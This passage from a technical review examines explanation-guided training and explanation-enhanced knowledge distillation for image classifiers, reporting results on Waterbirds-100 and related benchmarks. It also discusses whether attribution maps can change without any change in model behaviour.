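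| Teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 49.7 | 72.8 |
| Student, KD | 60.1 | 31.6 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 35.7 | 62.7 |
| Student, e²KD | 71.1 | 24.8 | 67.6 | 60.3 | 45.7 | 64.8 |

The two plain-KD students have similar maps even though their teachers' maps differ greatly. With e²KD, each student takes on its teacher's strengths and weaknesses. For example, the EPG teacher has a low IoU, and its e²KD student scores lower on IoU than the plain-KD student.

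The F1 scores are more informative than the map scores because the explanation term does not optimise F1 directly. F1 rose by 7.5 points with the EPG teacher and by 2.1 with the IoU teacher, whereas guidance with boxes mostly lowered it slightly. This makes sense because a box can only rule out clues, while a strong teacher's map also helps the student find useful ones.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested whether a student can inherit a property of its teacher's architecture. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches of 16×16 pixels. Shifting the image by 16 pixels gives the network the same patches in new positions, but shifting it by 8 changes every patch. The explanations of a B-cos ViT trained with plain KD therefore changed a lot under small shifts and resembled the original again only every 16 pixels. The explanations of its convolutional teacher, a B-cos DenseNet-169,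 changed much less and had a period of 4 pixels. With e²KD, the ViT's explanations also showed the 4-pixel pattern. Its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.3%, and its agreement with the teacher from 70.1% to 71.8%.

### Computing the teacher's maps only once

During training, the software crops and flips each image differently every time it is used, so the teacher normally has to process every new version. To avoid this repeated computation, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested "frozen" explanations. They ran the teacher once per image, stored its probabilities and explanation, and then cropped or flipped the stored explanation along with the image. The altered explanation is only approximate, because the teacher might have used other evidence if it had seen just the crop.

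With the B-cos DenseNet-169 as teacher and 50 images per class, a ResNet-18 student scored 33.4% when trained on frozen probabilities alone and 38.7% when frozen explanations were added. Plain KD with a live teacher reached 37.3%. On all of ImageNet, live KD did better, scoring 71.2% against 69.5% for frozen e²KD. A student trained on labels alone scored 68.7%, so frozen e²KD achieved only about a third of live KD's gain when images were plentiful.

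Training the ViT on frozen explanations also made its own explanations almost fully stable when the image shifted. A stored map moves exactly with the image, so it is a more consistent target than the convolutional teacher's own maps, which vary slightly under shifts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest that edited or precomputed maps could give networks other desired properties, even outside distillation.

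### Other ways to pass on a teacher's reasons

Other groups have developed the idea separately. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation* (2023), Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues had students learn from explanations over groups of features. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) uses the same cosine loss on GradCAM-style maps for a network that estimates distances from radar and camera data. In machine translation, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) fed the teacher's attribution maps into the student's attention mechanism. Two of the attribution methods brought the student's translations 20 to 30 points closer to the teacher's on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap between texts, but the benefit varied with the method.

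Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, trained students only on the teacher's explanations, not its probabilities. Half the time they explained the teacher's top class and half the time a random other class, so that the student would also learn why the teacher rejects an answer. They tested this on handwritten digits whose colours matched the label only in training. Their student reached 98.2% accuracy in the test, compared with 92.1% for a student that copied the teacher's internal features.

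They preferred layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back to the input pixels, and warned against optimising GradCAM. A GradCAM map scores positions in a late layer, and people read it as a map of the image, assuming that each position mostly reflects the part of the picture beneath it. Training that optimises the map can teach a network to break this assumption. A conventional e²KD student could therefore match its teacher's GradCAM map while using different pixels. B-cos students avoid this particular problem because their dynamic weights extend back to the input.

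Another approach is to train the student to match the teacher's internal computations and use heatmaps only for testing. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) distil only a few of the teacher's classes. At each layer, they find the directions in the teacher's activations that matter most for those classes and train the student to reproduce them. With a quarter of the training data for ImageNet's wading birds, one small student reached 91.2%, compared with 77.1% when it learnt from outputs alone. In another pair of networks, the student's heatmaps also correlated better with the teacher's, and the advantage over output-only distillation grew when data were scarce. Because the method does not train on heatmaps, this correlation is better evidence that the student shares the teacher's reasons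 than a heatmap score that the loss optimises. The paper does not compare the method with e²KD.

There is similar work on language models. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) raises the concern that a student may rely on internal shortcuts that its teacher does not use. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) aligns the student's internal components with the matching parts of the teacher, and reports that this produces better students than training on the teacher's outputs alone.

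Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, make the explanation part of the prediction. One network selects a small part of the input, and a second classifies from that part alone. The student learns both the teacher's selections and its predictions. On CIFAR-10, the smallest student, using about 15% of each image, improved from 79.7% without a teacher to 93.6% with one. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning the selections from that of learning the predictions.

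Dai and Goebel also reject agreement with human annotations as a test of a good explanation. They imagine a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. Highlighting the name would be a good explanation, because it shows what the model actually uses and lets the reader see that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. But in distillation, a student trained to match that explanation would learn to use the hospital's name too.

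## Does this training stop a model relying on misleading backgrounds?

A direct way to test whether a network relies on the background is to change the background and see whether the network's prediction changes. Both papers do this with Waterbirds-100, a dataset of bird images in which the background matches the type of bird in all of the training images but in only half of the test images.

### Two combinations missing from training

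The original Waterbirds dataset consists of birds from the CUB photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), 73% of the training images show landbirds on land and 22% show waterbirds on water, while only 4% show landbirds on water and 1% show waterbirds on land. Waterbirds-100 leaves these two rare groups out of the training set.

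A network that recognises only water can therefore label every training image correctly, and the labels do not favour the bird over the background. In the test, such a network would get the two familiar groups right and the two unseen groups wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. A network that used only the bird would do well on all four groups.

### Guidance with boxes on 1% of the images

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned networks with bounding boxes on a random 1% of the training images. They used the Energy loss, which rewards positive attribution inside the box, and the L1 loss, which rewards filling the box evenly. With the Energy loss applied at the input layer, a B-cos network's accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, and its overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%.

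They also trained the network on the same images to classify the background instead of the bird, with a loss that rewarded attribution outside the box. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 56.6% to 62.8%, and overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%.

The supplement has results for every group and type of network. The table below gives those for the Energy loss, in per cent. "LW" stands for landbirds on water and "WL" for waterbirds on land.

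| Network and guided layer | Bird task: LW | WL | Overall | Background task: LW | WL | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, unguided | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| B-cos, input | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| B-cos, final | 41.0 | 53.1 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 83.2 |
| X-DNN, unguided | 39.8 | 38.6 | 69.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| X-DNN, input | 47.0 | 49.2 | 73.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 82.6 |
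| X-DNN, final | 42.5 | 54.2 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Conventional, unguided | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 46.3 | 78.1 |
| Conventional, input | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 75.1 |
| Conventional, final | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 78.9 |

The B-cos network does worse on landbirds on water than on waterbirds on land, which Rao and colleagues call the "worst group". Guidance raised its accuracy on landbirds on water only from 37.2% to 40.4%. The "worst group" label probably comes from the original dataset, where waterbirds on land are the rarest group, but the Waterbirds-100 training set contains neither group. Judging by the published averages, landbirds on water make up nearly 40% of the test images and waterbirds on land about 11%, so a gain of 12.7 points on waterbirds on land raised overall accuracy by only 2.5 points.

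The conventional ResNet-50 guided at its final layer did better on birds than any B-cos network, although B-cos networks had clearly the best input-layer maps on ordinary photographs. The networks with the best maps were therefore not the ones whose behaviour changed most. This comparison between architectures is rough, because Rao and colleagues used one learning rate and one weight for the localisation loss throughout, which may have suited some networks better than others. The conventional network's results on the two unseen groups also varied a lot between the four runs, with standard deviations of 7.0 and 5.5 points.

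The gains on the reversed task are modest, but they are evidence that guidance changed the network's answers and not only its explanation maps. The answers moved in opposite directions depending on whether the loss rewarded the inside or the outside of the box. Without guidance, the same network serves for both tasks, so its two accuracies on an unseen group add up to 100%. The unguided B-cos network classified 43.4% of waterbirds on land by the bird and the other 56.6% by the background. Guidance towards the bird raised the first figure to 56.1%, while guidance towards the background lowered it to 37.2%. The two kinds of guidance thus produced a difference of almost 19 points with boxes on 1% of the images. For landbirds on water, the difference was about 11 points.

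The conventional network fails this test when guided at the input layer. On images of landbirds on water, it followed the bird in 42.4% of cases when guided towards the bird, but in 49.3% when guided towards the background. Guidance towards the background also lowered this network's overall accuracy on the background task in three of four set-ups, and raised it by 0.8 points in the fourth, which used the Energy loss at the final layer. The network's input-level maps, computed with Input×Gradient, were already noisy on ordinary photographs, and here they also seem to be a poor way to steer its behaviour.

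Even where guidance works, much of the reliance on the background remains. The guided B-cos network still follows the background in about 60% of images of landbirds on water. In one of the failures Rao and colleagues show, a network guided to classify the background still bases its decision on a waterbird and misclassifies a land scene as water. Its explanation map highlights the bird, so anyone inspecting the map could see the cause of the error.

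### Passing a guided teacher's habits to a student

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used guided ResNet-50 networks from the first paper as teachers and trained students on the same biased images. The conventional teacher was right on 61.2% of the unseen combinations and the B-cos teacher on 55.1%. Neither score is far above the 50% expected from guessing, which limited how much good behaviour a student could learn. The B-cos teacher was also unusually accurate for a guided B-cos network, since the averages in the first paper imply about 44%.

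Ordinary distillation is badly suited to this task. Bird and background match in every training image, so a teacher that uses the bird gives nearly the same probabilities as one that uses the background. The explanation maps that e²KD adds to the loss can show which of the two the teacher uses.

The table shows results, in per cent, for four students of the conventional teacher on the unseen combinations. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

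| Student | KD: accuracy | Agreement | e²KD: accuracy | Agreement | Both networks right, KD → e²KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 55.5 | 32.2 | 64.4 | 19 → 29 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 59.0 | 37.8 | 68.7 | 24 → 34 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 68.2 | 20 → 33 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 57.1 | 37.0 | 68.6 | 21 → 33 |

With only two classes, two networks agree when both are right or both are wrong. It follows that

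both right = (teacher's accuracy + student's accuracy + agreement − 100) / 2

provided that all three figures cover the same test images with the same weighting. For ConvNeXt with plain KD, this gives (61.2 + 20.5 + 55.5 − 100)/2 = 18.6%. With e²KD it gives 28.9%. The share of images on which both networks are wrong hardly changes, from 36.9% to 35.5%. The extra agreement therefore comes from images that the teacher classifies correctly, and the student is not simply copying more of its mistakes.

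That is a real improvement, but all four students remain below the 50% expected from guessing. The ConvNeXt student still follows the background on about two thirds of the unseen combinations, so calling it "right for the right reasons" would overstate the result.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried mixup, which blends pairs of training images, first alone and then with training five times as long. Each change improved agreement with the teacher for both plain KD and e²KD, and e²KD stayed ahead in every setting, for both conventional and B-cos networks. Mixup may help because a blend of a landbird on land and a waterbird on water contains conflicting clues, so the teacher's output reveals more about which clues it uses. The researchers see the results as further evidence that plain KD might be enough with long enough training. They propose Waterbirds-100 as a benchmark for faithful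 distillation, with 100% agreement on the unseen combinations as the target. Their conventional teacher misclassifies 39% of those images, so a student that fully agreed with it would make the same errors.

The two papers also chose their final models differently. Rao and colleagues used a validation set to choose between training checkpoints, and removed the unseen combinations from it because keeping them would leak information about the test. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues kept them in and chose the settings with the best overall validation accuracy. Their distillation results are therefore more optimistic than what someone with only the biased data would get. The choice may also favour e²KD a little, because in the main comparison of conventional networks they tried eight combinations of settings for e²KD and two for plain KD.

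### Could the map change without the model?

The main objection to training on explanations is that the loss might teach a network to produce better explanation maps without changing how it makes decisions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives this worry a mathematical basis by proving that, for any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on all the data and almost any chosen explanation map. The proof covers plain gradients, Input×Gradient and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

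Someone can reshape a network's gradient without changing any of its answers on real data. This is possible because real images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and training fixes the network's output only on that part. The gradient also depends on the output for combinations that never occur, and far more directions lead away from the real images than along them.

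Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then includes tax paid, which is always 0.4 × income, as a third input and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the formula. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no score changes. But for a man with an income of 1, the contributions are now 0.9 from gender, 400.1 from income and −400 from tax, which makes gender look negligible even though it still almost entirely determines the score.

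Anders and colleagues trained such manipulated copies of neural networks. Their loss penalizes differences from both the original network's outputs and a chosen target map. The e²KD loss has the same form, with the teacher's map as the target. A small e²KD loss alone therefore doesn't prove that the student uses the teacher's features.

Other work supports this. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that models can receive the same attribution even when they behave very differently, including in the behaviour someone wants to test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews attacks in which a barely visible change to an image greatly alters the attribution map but hardly affects the prediction. The vulnerable methods include GradCAM, which the conventional e²KD students match.

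These results establish that a model's explanation map can change while its outputs stay the same. They don't establish that ordinary guidance has this effect, because Anders and colleagues explicitly required unchanged outputs. Their theorem also concerns behaviour on the data, and the unseen groups in Waterbirds-100 lie outside the training data. On those groups, both guidance and e²KD did change the models' predictions, mostly in the intended direction.

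### What B-cos maps guarantee

Supporters of B-cos networks can also reply that the network computes its score as W(x)x, so the contributions in its map add up exactly to that score. If guidance removes every contribution from the water, the water no longer adds anything to the "waterbird" score.

But W(x) depends on the whole image, including the water. A network could give the bird's pixels positive weights for "waterbird" when there is water around them and negative weights when there is land. Its contributions would lie entirely on the bird and add up to the score, even though the background alone decided the answer. Similarly, the manipulated contributions in the loan example (0.9, 400.1 and −400) still sum to the original score of 1. But B-cos training pushes weights to align with the input, which should make such enormous cancelling weights harder to produce. Anders and colleagues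 could not test this because their paper appeared two years before the first one on B-cos networks.

Böhle recognises the underlying problem in his thesis, noting that any tile in the grid pointing game can influence any class score. His own test of post-hoc methods therefore connected each score to only one tile. He also cites an experiment on synthetic images in which researchers removed parts of the object, and B-cos explanations compared favourably with other methods. This is better evidence than the sum alone, because it checks a map against how the network responds when the image changes. But these B-cos networks had not been trained on their explanations, and such training could weaken the connection between the map and the network's behaviour.

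Researchers often judge an explanation method by how much of its attribution falls on the object. In his thesis, Böhle argues that this makes human expectations the standard of correctness and risks confirmation bias, because a method scores well for showing what people hope to see. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water, an accurate map of it should have a poor EPG score. The problem also affects guidance, which uses the same score as its training target. A rise in EPG could mean that the network has stopped using the water, or only that its map has stopped showing it.

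### Later tests of explanation losses

Dembinsky and colleagues, whose losses improved maps far more than accuracy, also tested which evidence their networks used by showing them images containing only the object or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the unguided ResNet-18 was more accurate on the square alone than on the object alone at every correlation strength they tried.

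Training on extra copies of the images with the background removed was the most reliable way to make networks rely more on the object. The losses on attribution maps had smaller and less consistent effects. Removing the background helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the whole image, because the tint also covers the object. In that case the map losses compared better with background removal, though they were still not very effective.

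One result from Dembinsky and colleagues comes close to answering the objection directly. They combined all their training objectives on the images with the strongest link between square and label. The network became more accurate when the square no longer helped, and it did better on the object alone and worse on the square alone. Its maps also moved onto the object, but they became worse at predicting which changes to the image would affect the output. They conclude that training changed the explanation more than the behaviour, so the maps made the improvement look larger than it was.

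*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, by Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, reports better results, comparing methods by their accuracy on the worst group of test images. On Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a misleading mark added, ordinary training reached 22.4%. Penalising input gradients in the irrelevant region, as in the 2017 method of Ross and colleagues, raised this to 85.4%. Average accuracy also rose, from 63.9% to 92.2%, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain why Dembinsky and colleagues found gains of at most 1.6 points. Their average includes weak shortcuts that left little to correct, which may explain part of the difference.

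Ghitu and colleagues also explain that plain gradients are a weak signal because a gradient gives the slope at only one image, and the slope can be zero there but steep a short distance away. Their loss therefore penalises the largest gradient within a range of changes to the irrelevant pixels. If the gradient stays small throughout that range, changing those pixels within it can't change the output much, so the loss constrains the model's behaviour as well as its explanation map. Computing the largest gradient exactly is impractical for large networks, so they approximate it by sampling at random, searching adversarially for changes that make it large, or calculating an upper bound.

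The version with the upper bound reached 94.7% accuracy on the worst group of Decoy MNIST. On photographs of skin lesions, worst-group accuracy was 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with the plain gradient penalty and 71.5% with the upper bound. The plain penalty lowered average accuracy on these photographs from 82.0% to 72.5%, while the upper-bound version raised it to 85.4%. On a set of ImageNet photographs with marked backgrounds, the researchers measured how strongly the networks reacted to changes in the object compared with changes elsewhere. The plain penalty raised this score from 48.5 to 51.6, and the adversarial version raised it to 68.5 with no loss of accuracy.
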